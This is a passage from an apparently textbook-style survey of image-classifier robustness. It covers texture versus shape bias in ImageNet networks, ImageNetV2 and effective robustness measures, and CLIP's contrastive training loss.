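To see whether a network could learn to use shape instead, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, an object's texture no longer indicates its class, but its outline mostly remains. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can favor either texture or shape, depending on its training images.

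The paper's title goes on to say that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", and the evidence for this is weaker. The group also trained one network on both sets of images, and then trained it further on ImageNet alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, later measured the shape bias of both versions, which completes the comparison. The last column is the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better:

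| ResNet-50 trained on | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22% | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 37% | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 23% | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network with by far the highest shape bias was much less accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs and no better on ImageNet-C, though it was more accurate on most of the distortions from the group's earlier study. The only network that improved on the standard one's ImageNet accuracy had almost the same shape bias, and it also raised detection precision on PASCAL VOC from 70.7% to 75.1%. Varied training images probably explain these gains better than reliance on shape does, as with AugMix and DeepAugment.

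### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, asked how accurate a network could be if it had no access to overall shape. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 with most of the 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, so each final feature depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores every patch for every class, and the network averages the scores:

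zₖ = (1/N) × Σₙ wₖ · f(patch n)

Here f gives the features of a patch, wₖ holds the weights for class k, and N is the number of patches. The average does not depend on the order of the patches, so a BagNet is a bag of visual words with learned features.

The BagNet that used 33-pixel patches reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%, although each patch covers about 2% of the image. With 17-pixel patches, accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. The best Fisher-vector result on the 2010 competition images was 74.3%. The test images differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the advantage of convolutional networks came from better local features, and less from assembling those features into whole objects.

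Stylized-ImageNet is much harder to solve this way. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested models on it, the 9-pixel BagNet's top-5 accuracy was 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

BagNets prove that local cues are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, but ordinary networks might also use other cues. There is good evidence that VGG-16 relies mostly on local ones. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that kept their local features but destroyed the objects' overall shape, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. When they masked several separate patches at once, the effect was close to the sum of the effects of masking each alone, as it would be in a BagNet. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 combined distant parts of the image more, and the scrambling method does not work on them.

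The most informative patches were often not textures in the everyday sense. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, typewriters by their keys, and the tench, a fish often photographed in anglers' hands, by human fingers against a greenish background.

### Augmentation, objective and architecture

Hermann and colleagues tested whether convolution itself causes the texture bias. If it does, networks should find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, which suggests that the bias comes from something about training on ImageNet.

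The largest influence they found was augmentation. Standard training uses random crops that can contain as little as 8% of a photograph, so they often cut off the outline and leave a piece of surface. Switching to central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. The group then kept random crops and added other changes one after another. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes:

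| Change, added to those above | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 | Sketch top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent alteration | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

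The final network used shape more, giving the shape class for 38.3% of the conflict images instead of 11.7%. But the gains in sketch accuracy did not match the gains in shape use. Colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches. The rise in shape bias from 36% to 62% added less than one point and lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost five points.

The training objective had a smaller effect. SimCLR, which uses contrastive training on altered copies of images without labels, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training. A network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so SimCLR's advantage came from the alterations. Architecture also had little effect. Replacing convolution with attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, left shape bias at about 20%.

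Networks with a texture bias also encoded a lot of information about shape. A linear classifier applied to AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape of 77.9% of the conflict images and the texture of 65.6%. Some of this shape information disappeared in the later layers.

Large models trained on web images and text lean more towards shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) reported a shape bias of about 60% for a large version of CLIP. Models that answer questions about images scored between 52.9% and 73.8%, well above ResNet-50 but well below people.

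### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict is a poor guide to which cues it needs in ordinary photographs. The network may follow a cue because it is more conspicuous in the artificial image, even if the network could easily recognize objects without it.

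They also object to the images and the procedure. The supposed textures contained colours and pieces of contour as well as surface patterns. Style transfer also spread the textures over the background, so a network that adds up evidence across the image received more evidence for the texture class. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

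The objection about backgrounds has independent support. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) found that shape bias rose in every model they tested as they made the background texture less prominent. The white-background control in the original paper also supports the objection. It is less clear how much the icons mattered, since people favoured shape even when told to ignore it.

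Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 classes. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6×6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes such as eyes and wheels. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of class names instead of icons. The figures are shares of each viewer's accuracy on the intact images:

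| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape rather than texture. Fur is still recognizable as fur inside a 37-pixel tile, so a network that relied mainly on fur should have stayed accurate when the tiles were shuffled. The researchers found that modern training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 retained when local shape was removed, so the weakness is not built into the architecture. Some of that improvement may be specific to the test, because modern training includes image alterations that resemble tile shuffling.

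The comparison between cues is less even than the table suggests. By the group's measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture in an image, whereas 6×6 shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so the filter would be expected to do less damage. The test also used only photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, apart from some additions to three classes. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average accuracy retained was 62% with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed. Texture therefore matters more on the full task than the 16-class test implies, although local shape still mattered more in 88% of classes.

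The gap between people and ResNet-50 also depends on the scoring. The group counted a network's answer only if its probability exceeded one half, a condition that people did not face. When the group took the most probable class instead, ResNet-50 retained 36% of its accuracy without local shape, up from 28% but still less than half of what people retained.

### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues agree that the original images are flawed, but they don't think removing cues solves the problem. They showed 22 people random samples of the conflict images and asked them to name both the shape and the texture in each. People identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time, so the 95.9% shape bias in people may partly reflect textures they could not identify. In some images, though, the texture overwhelms the shape, as in a keyboard covered in elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues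 had noted that many images seemed hard for both people and networks.

Another weakness of the shape-bias formula is that it excludes images for which a network gives neither the shape class nor the texture class. A network that gives the shape class for 8% of images and the texture class for 2% scores 80%, the same as one that gives them for 80% and 20%. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising shape, if its recognition of texture declines by a larger proportion.

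Kim and colleagues also object to restricting the answers to a list of permitted classes. Suppose a network's first three guesses for a cat-shaped image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". If rabbit is not on the list, the test records "cat" and counts it as a correct use of shape. On average, convolutional networks gave the correct shape class for 20% of conflict images with the restricted list, but for only 4% when all of ImageNet's classes counted. But ResNet-50's shape bias changed little, from 22% with the restricted list to 18% or 19% without it.

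Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, tests shape and texture in separate images. It has ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry and cheetah. Each class has 300 images. The shape images show white contours on black, and the texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. For N images, a network's sensitivity to a cue is

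sensitivity = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

where rᵢ is the rank of the correct answer among all the network's possible answers. A correct first guess adds 1 to the sum, a correct second guess adds 0.5, and a correct answer in 100th place adds 0.01.

ResNet-50 scored almost the same for shape (0.563) and texture (0.568). The new measure also shows that a network's shape-bias ratio can rise while its sensitivity to shape falls. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, raised shape bias on the old test to as much as 74%. On REFINED-BIAS, the network that reached 74% had a shape sensitivity of 0.43, lower than the standard ResNet-50's.

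Kim and colleagues criticise Burgert's method for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for relying on ratios. They also tested the method on networks whose training should have increased their use of shape. It showed no significant change for some types of training, and a shift towards texture for networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet and similar images. The complaint about ratios seems overstated, since Burgert and colleagues report the result for each cue separately and divide only by the network's own accuracy on intact images.

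REFINED-BIAS is also limited, because it takes its shapes and textures from different classes, chosen for being easy to recognise. The even score for ResNet-50 therefore compares its use of shape in classes such as hourglasses with its use of texture in classes such as strawberries. It does not show that the network uses the two cues equally in a typical photograph. When Kim and colleagues included less distinctive classes, the results became mixed and harder to interpret.

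### Local cues and the word "texture"

Some researchers still defend a strong form of the original claim. In the talk *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argued that texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data will not remove it. Kayyam trained small networks on 28×28-pixel images of striped squares and dotted circles, then swapped the patterns. The networks classified the new images by pattern rather than shape. But networks without convolution did the same, so the experiment does not single out convolution as the cause. A fixed architectural bias is also hard to reconcile with the 81% shape bias of a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

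Kayyam's accompanying paper, *Position*, makes the more useful point that researchers have confused sensitivity to local contours with recognition of global shape. The definitions in the two main papers differ on this point. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as shape. A network that responds to the neck of a bottle would therefore be using texture by the first definition and local shape by the second.

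The results are much more consistent about the size of the features. On REFINED-BIAS, sensitivity to shape rises from 0.05 for the 9-pixel BagNet to 0.24 for the 33-pixel one, and to 0.56 for ResNet-50, whose features can draw on the whole image. Standard ImageNet networks depend more on small local features than people do. The criticism of the conflict images does not undermine this finding, because BagNets and tile shuffling support it without style transfer. It is much less certain that those features are mainly textures. Researchers still use both kinds of test, and *The Shape of Events* (2026) combines conflict images with shuffled and rotated tiles.

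Relying on local detail can also help a network. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard ResNeXt-50 with a version whose filters covered a wider area to encourage the use of shape. The altered network was 3.1 points more accurate on sketches but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds, which often have similar outlines and different coats.

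## ImageNetV2 and the measurement of effective robustness

In 2019 Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could, whereas ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and the images with conflicting cues depart from ImageNet on purpose. Existing models were about 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original validation set, but they ranked in almost the same order. Researchers later used this regularity to separate robustness from accuracy.

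### Rebuilding the validation set

Almost all of ImageNet's validation images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the group searched Flickr for the same synonyms. It looked mainly for photographs from the year after July 2012, when the competition data came out, because the good photographs from earlier years might already be in ImageNet. It sorted the results by upload date, since Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet. After extra searches for difficult classes, it had 208,145 candidates.

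At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each candidate image, and its selection frequency is the share who picked it as an example of the class. Every grid of images they saw also included original validation images, so the group could measure how often the same workers picked those. For each class, the group then drew ten new images with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the validation images. The resulting 10,000 images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the validation images.

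Finally, the group inspected every image over 33 rounds of review and replaced mislabeled images, near-duplicates and drawings. This review raised a ResNet's accuracy by about 4 points, so it did not cause the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2.

### Lower scores in the same order

The best network's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to 63.3%. In top-5 accuracy, the best network went from 96.2% to 90.1%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the ImageNet competition. Yet none of the 67 models moved more than five places in the top-1 ranking. For the convolutional networks, a straight line gave a good prediction of the new score:

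new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

One possible cause of the drop is reuse of the validation set. If years of tuning had fitted models to those images, later models should have gained less on new images than on old ones. The slope of 1.11 means they gained slightly more. Recht and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out a different group of training images and testing the model on that group. Its top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% each time, close to its 92.5% on the validation set and far above its 84.7% on ImageNetV2. Reuse could still have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which would not show in the slope, but it is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

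The choice of images has a large effect, as the scores on the group's three versions of the new test set show:

| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most often picked | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The matching may have made the main version harder than intended. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers would pick an image, and most of the Flickr candidates were poor. Some of the new images probably scored well by chance and were less typical than the validation images they were supposed to match. This would affect the size of the drop more than the models' ranking. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on the old and new images, so whatever made the new ones harder for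 networks had much less effect on people.

### Fisher vectors on the same line

Recht and colleagues also tested three Fisher-vector systems, which used SIFT and colour features with 16, 64 or 256 clusters. They allow a direct check on whether the change of model in 2012 made recognition more robust or only more accurate. The last two columns show what two different lines predict for the new images:

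| Model | Original | New | Fall in points | Straight line | Probit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5L | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 | 64.3% | 64.2% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors, 256 clusters | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 18.8% | 25.3% |
| Fisher vectors, 64 clusters | 28.3% | 19.2% | 9.1 | 11.2% | 19.9% |
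| Fisher vectors, 16 clusters | 21.2% | 15.0% | 6.2 | 3.3% | 14.5% |

The weakest system looks the most robust if we judge by the fall in points, as AlexNet did on ImageNet-C. The straight line for convolutional networks is just as misleading at this level. It predicts 3.3% for the weakest system, so the actual 15.0% looks like a remarkable success.

Converting accuracies to probits removes the problem. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area under the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a rise from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as one from 50% to 84%. The last column of the table comes from a line drawn on this scale through only AlexNet and PNASNet-5L. The line predicts the scores of all three Fisher-vector systems to within 1.2 points. Recht and colleagues fitted a probit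 line to all 67 models and found that it described both families accurately.

The move to convolutional networks therefore raised accuracy on the new images by about as much as the gain on the old ones would predict, with no sign of added robustness. The evidence is limited, though, because the three systems are versions of one design and their top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the published Fisher-vector results from 2012. ImageNetV2 is also a mild shift. Its photographs come from the same website and went through the same kind of sorting, so we can't infer from it how well Fisher vectors would have recognized an upturned chair in a bathroom.

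Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why such a line might appear. Suppose that each image has a difficulty, that difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and that a model with skill s classifies an image of difficulty t correctly with probability Φ(s − t). Its accuracy on the whole set is then

acc = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

For two test sets, eliminating s gives

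Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = u × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + v

with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1). All models fall on one line, whatever their skill. The line through AlexNet and PNASNet-5L has a slope of 0.94 and an intercept of −0.30, which in this model means that the new images are harder on average and slightly more varied in difficulty. The group presents this only as an illustration. It assumes that every model finds the same images hard, and a robust model would be one that breaks this assumption.

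### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues used a line of this kind to calculate effective robustness. If acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where β gives the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. To find β, they took 78 models trained only on ImageNet's usual training set with no special attention to robustness. They fitted a line on the logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). This scale stretches the two ends of the range, much as the probit does.

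For example, ImageNetV2 produces a line with a slope of roughly 1 and an intercept of roughly −0.6. A model with 76% standard accuracy has a logit of 1.15. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.55, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of about 63.5%. If the model scores 70% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is about 6.5 points.

Ranking models by shifted accuracy alone would give a different order. A model with 90% standard accuracy and 80% shifted accuracy classifies more of the shifted images correctly than the one that scored 70%, but the line predicts 83.2% for it, so its effective robustness is −3.2 points.

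Effective robustness can also mislead, because a model can gain it by becoming less accurate. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe a model that sometimes ignores the image and guesses at random. If the 76% model in the example guessed half the time among 1,000 classes, its standard accuracy would be about 38% and its shifted accuracy about 32%. The line predicts a shifted accuracy of 25% for a model with 38% standard accuracy, so the model would have gained more than 6 points of effective robustness by guessing.

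Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. For a model f′ made by applying some method to a model f, it is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

The guessing model has a relative robustness of about −32 points. A useful method should raise both effective and relative robustness, but some real methods raise only the first. Taori and colleagues tested models on groups of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, and gave a model credit only if it classified every frame in a group correctly. On one such test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5. They were more consistent than ordinary models of the same accuracy, but ordinary training would have led to higher scores on the test.

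### Results for 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. Their main categories were 78 standard models, 86 built or trained to be robust, and 30 trained on substantially more data. (These add up to 194, although the paper gives the total as 204.) Most of the conditions were synthetic. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and single frames from two video collections.

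A model's ImageNet accuracy predicted its accuracy on the shifted test sets well. The fitted line's r², the share of variation it explains, was 1.00 after rounding for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and one video set, and 0.83 for the other video set, whose classes match ImageNet's less closely. Models lost much more accuracy on ObjectNet than on ImageNetV2, but ImageNet accuracy predicted their ObjectNet scores nearly as well. Knowing a model's design therefore adds little to the prediction.

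The next table gives a selection of the results. The column for corruptions is the average accuracy over 38 types, including those in ImageNet-C:

| Model | Training | ImageNet | Corruptions | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Standard | 56.5% | 21.6% | −0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
| PNASNet-5L | Standard | 82.7% | 61.8% | +0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
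| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 39.4% | +1.40 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram photographs | 82.7% | 60.8% | +1.59 |
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.09 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | 79.2% | 53.5% | −0.23 |

Six years of new designs, from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L, added 26 points of ImageNet accuracy but only half a point of effective robustness. Even that half-point may not be meaningful, because ordinary ResNet-50s that different groups had trained on the same images ranged from −0.77 to +0.31 in effective robustness. A difference of a point between two models could therefore come from details of training. By this standard, AugMix and DeepAugment had no clear effect on ImageNetV2. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised effective robustness, but it lowered the network's overall accuracy so much that relative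 robustness was strongly negative.

Training on more varied data was the main exception. The four ResNeXt-101 networks pretrained on a billion Instagram photographs scored between 1.26 and 1.59, which is unlikely to be chance. EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the collection, was trained partly on JFT-300M, Google's internal set of 300 million images, and scored 1.11. But these gains are small. EfficientNet-L2 still lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 the line predicts.

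More data did not always help either. The ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M saw roughly 300 times as many images as a standard model, but its effective robustness was −0.23. Several networks pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of nearly 22,000 classes also fell below the line, one by 1.35 points. However, the ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 of those classes had the highest effective robustness in the table.

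To isolate the effect of dataset size, Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on subsets ranging from half to one thirty-second of the usual training set, and on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Less data lowered accuracy on both the old and the new images, but the models stayed on the line. More images of the same kind therefore seem to improve accuracy without adding robustness, at least up to ImageNet's size. The Instagram photographs differ from ImageNet in source, variety and number, and any of these differences might account for the gain. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to natural shifts would probably require new algorithms. CLIP, which appeared the following year, lay much further above the line. It is also uncertain whether ImageNet accuracy is a suitable baseline for models that learned mainly from other images.

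### Synthetic and natural robustness

Taori and colleagues used their many models to check whether robustness to corruptions predicts robustness to natural shifts. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and about zero with effective robustness on ObjectNet. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix was almost 17 points more accurate than the standard network on corrupted images, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was close to zero. Robustness to adversarial changes was no better a predictor, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.26.

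Some corruptions were better predictors than the average, such as ImageNet-C's brightness changes, which had a correlation of 0.56 with ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28, so the correlation does not mean that learning to handle brightness changes helps with new photographs.

Transfer was better for some other shifts. On single video frames, the correlation with corruptions was 0.61 for one collection and 0.52 for the other. This may be because video frames are often blurred and compressed. On the second collection, training on JPEG compression raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.3 points and its effective robustness to 5.4 points.

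Hendrycks and colleagues, who developed DeepAugment, had argued for transfer using ImageNet-R, a set of renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings and sculptures. Taori and colleagues confirmed that DeepAugment and AugMix together gave ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. Across all non-standard models, however, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35. A model trained on extra data from Instagram reached 29.1 points, though nobody outside the company knew how many drawings and paintings that data contained. If it contained many, ImageNet-R was less of a shift for such models than for ones trained on ImageNet. The two groups' results are compatible, because training on altered images can help with renditions, whose surfaces and colours differ from those of photographs, while doing almost nothing for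 new ordinary photographs.

### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A is a natural distribution shift that covers 200 ImageNet classes. Its images are labelled photographs from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and elsewhere, and it includes only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Researchers call this selection method adversarial filtering, although the images are unaltered.

ImageNet-A's filter produces a bend in the results at ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models below that level score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A, while above it each additional point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit a separate line to each side of the bend to calculate effective robustness. Methods meant to improve robustness had little effect.

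Early models scored low on ImageNet-A partly because of how its images were selected. Images that one network gets wrong will also be hard for other networks that make similar mistakes, even if the images have nothing else in common. Rapid progress on ImageNet-A is therefore weak evidence of a jump in robustness. Taori and colleagues compare ImageNet-A with Swag, a language test filtered in the same way. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%, but two months later a new model, BERT, reached 86%.

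### Where the line holds and where it breaks

Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other tasks, using more than 3,000 trained models. On ImageNetV2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models, measured on the probit scale. A line fitted almost as well for satellite photographs taken in later years. On CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of its test set, 1,060 models fell on one line, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and other methods that predate modern deep learning. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training images moved it along the line but not off it. The result makes the match between Fisher vectors and convolutional networks look less like a coincidence, although the older classifiers did not include Fisher vectors and CIFAR-10 is a much easier task than ImageNet.

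*Accuracy on the Line* also gives a mathematical account of the pattern. Suppose that two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier that learned only from the original data,

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

The random movement has almost no effect because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier relies on. The error in the formula shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The argument fails if the classifier has learned something about the direction of the shift, for example from pretraining on other data. Such a classifier may rise above the line, which is consistent with varied data being the main exception in Taori's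 results.

Pretraining had mixed effects. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or satellite photographs became more accurate but stayed on the line. On photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, pretrained networks followed a different line from those trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet may have helped the networks recognize objects from varied viewpoints, which would help with a camera in a new place but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 also left the usual line, losing less accuracy on the new test set.

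The pattern does not hold for some shifts. On a set of tissue samples used for tumour detection, models with 95% accuracy on hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new hospital. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, the figure rose to 93%. This agrees with the mathematical account, which requires the shift to preserve the overall shape of the data's variation. Accuracy on corrupted images followed a line more closely for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, and the group could not explain why.

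Models with higher standard accuracy can even have lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to reverse the correlation, and proved when a linear classifier must have a large error on shifted data. Shortcuts can have the same effect if models use them in place of the features that identify the object. A good fit to the ImageNetV2 line doesn't rule out such shortcuts. A model that identifies sea lions by the water around them could stay on the line, since the new photographs presumably also show sea lions near water.

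Where the line does hold, it is a demanding standard for new methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found a similar result for algorithms that learn from several kinds of data to handle a new kind. When they ran ordinary training carefully and chose every model's settings by the same rules, it matched the specialised algorithms across seven datasets.

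## CLIP: training on 400 million image–text pairs

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which it had trained on 400 million web images, each paired with text, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. CLIP scored about six points above the ImageNetV2 line. In Taori and colleagues' tests, even networks pretrained on a billion Instagram photographs had scored only about a point and a half above it. CLIP's lead over standard networks was much larger on other natural distribution shifts.

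Earlier models had also learned classes from text. OpenAI's announcement of CLIP cites a 2016 project at Facebook's AI laboratory as the model's main inspiration. Ang Li and colleagues there trained a network on 30 million Flickr photographs with their titles, descriptions and tags. Given only the names of ImageNet's classes, that network was 11.5% accurate, while the best version of CLIP reached 76.2%.

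To collect the training data, CLIP's developers searched the web with about 500,000 queries, including common words from English Wikipedia and the names of WordNet synsets. They kept up to 20,000 image–text pairs for each query. Nobody checked the pairs by hand, and the text often describes the image poorly. A photograph of a whippet might come with "our whippet at the beach", or just with a date or a joke.

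### Matching images with texts

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns text into a vector with the same number of dimensions. The developers tried both ResNets and vision transformers as the image encoder. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of an image vector and a text vector is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

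Each training step uses a batch of N pairs. CLIP compares every image in the batch with every text, which gives an N×N table of similarities. The N entries on the diagonal are the similarities of true pairs, and training raises them relative to the other N² − N entries. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion entries.

Let uᵢ be the vector of image i, vⱼ the vector of text j, and sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ·vⱼ)/τ their similarity divided by a temperature τ. The loss is

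L = −(1/2N) × Σᵢ [ln(exp(sᵢᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)) + ln(exp(sᵢᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ))]

The first logarithm is the softmax loss that AlexNet used, except that the classes are the N texts in the batch and the correct class is the text that came with image i. The second is the same loss with the N images as the possible answers for text i. The two terms have equal weight, so the loss is symmetric.

The temperature τ is necessary because a cosine can't exceed 1. Even if a true pair had a cosine of 1 and every mismatched pair had a cosine of −1, the softmax without τ would give the right text a probability of only about 0.02% in a batch of 32,768. Dividing the cosines by a small τ increases the differences between them. CLIP learns τ along with its other weights, starting from 0.07, with a minimum of 0.01.

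Suppose a batch has three pairs, with these cosines and a temperature of 0.1:

| | "our whippet at the beach" | "steel kettle" | "blue teapot" | Probability of the right text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whippet photo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.844 |
| Kettle photo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.787 |
| Teapot photo | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.468 |
| Probability of the right image | 0.844 | 0.665 | 0.665 | |

For the whippet photo, dividing by 0.1 gives scores of 3, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives the right text a probability of 0.844. The losses for the three rows are 0.17, 0.24 and 0.76, which average 0.39. The losses for the three columns are 0.17, 0.41 and 0.41, which average 0.33. The total loss is the mean of the two averages, 0.36. The teapot photo contributes the most because it matches "steel kettle" as well as it matches its own text, so training moves its vector away from "steel kettle" and towards its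 own text. At a temperature of 0.01, the teapot photo's row would account for almost all of the loss. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the pairs that the model still confuses.

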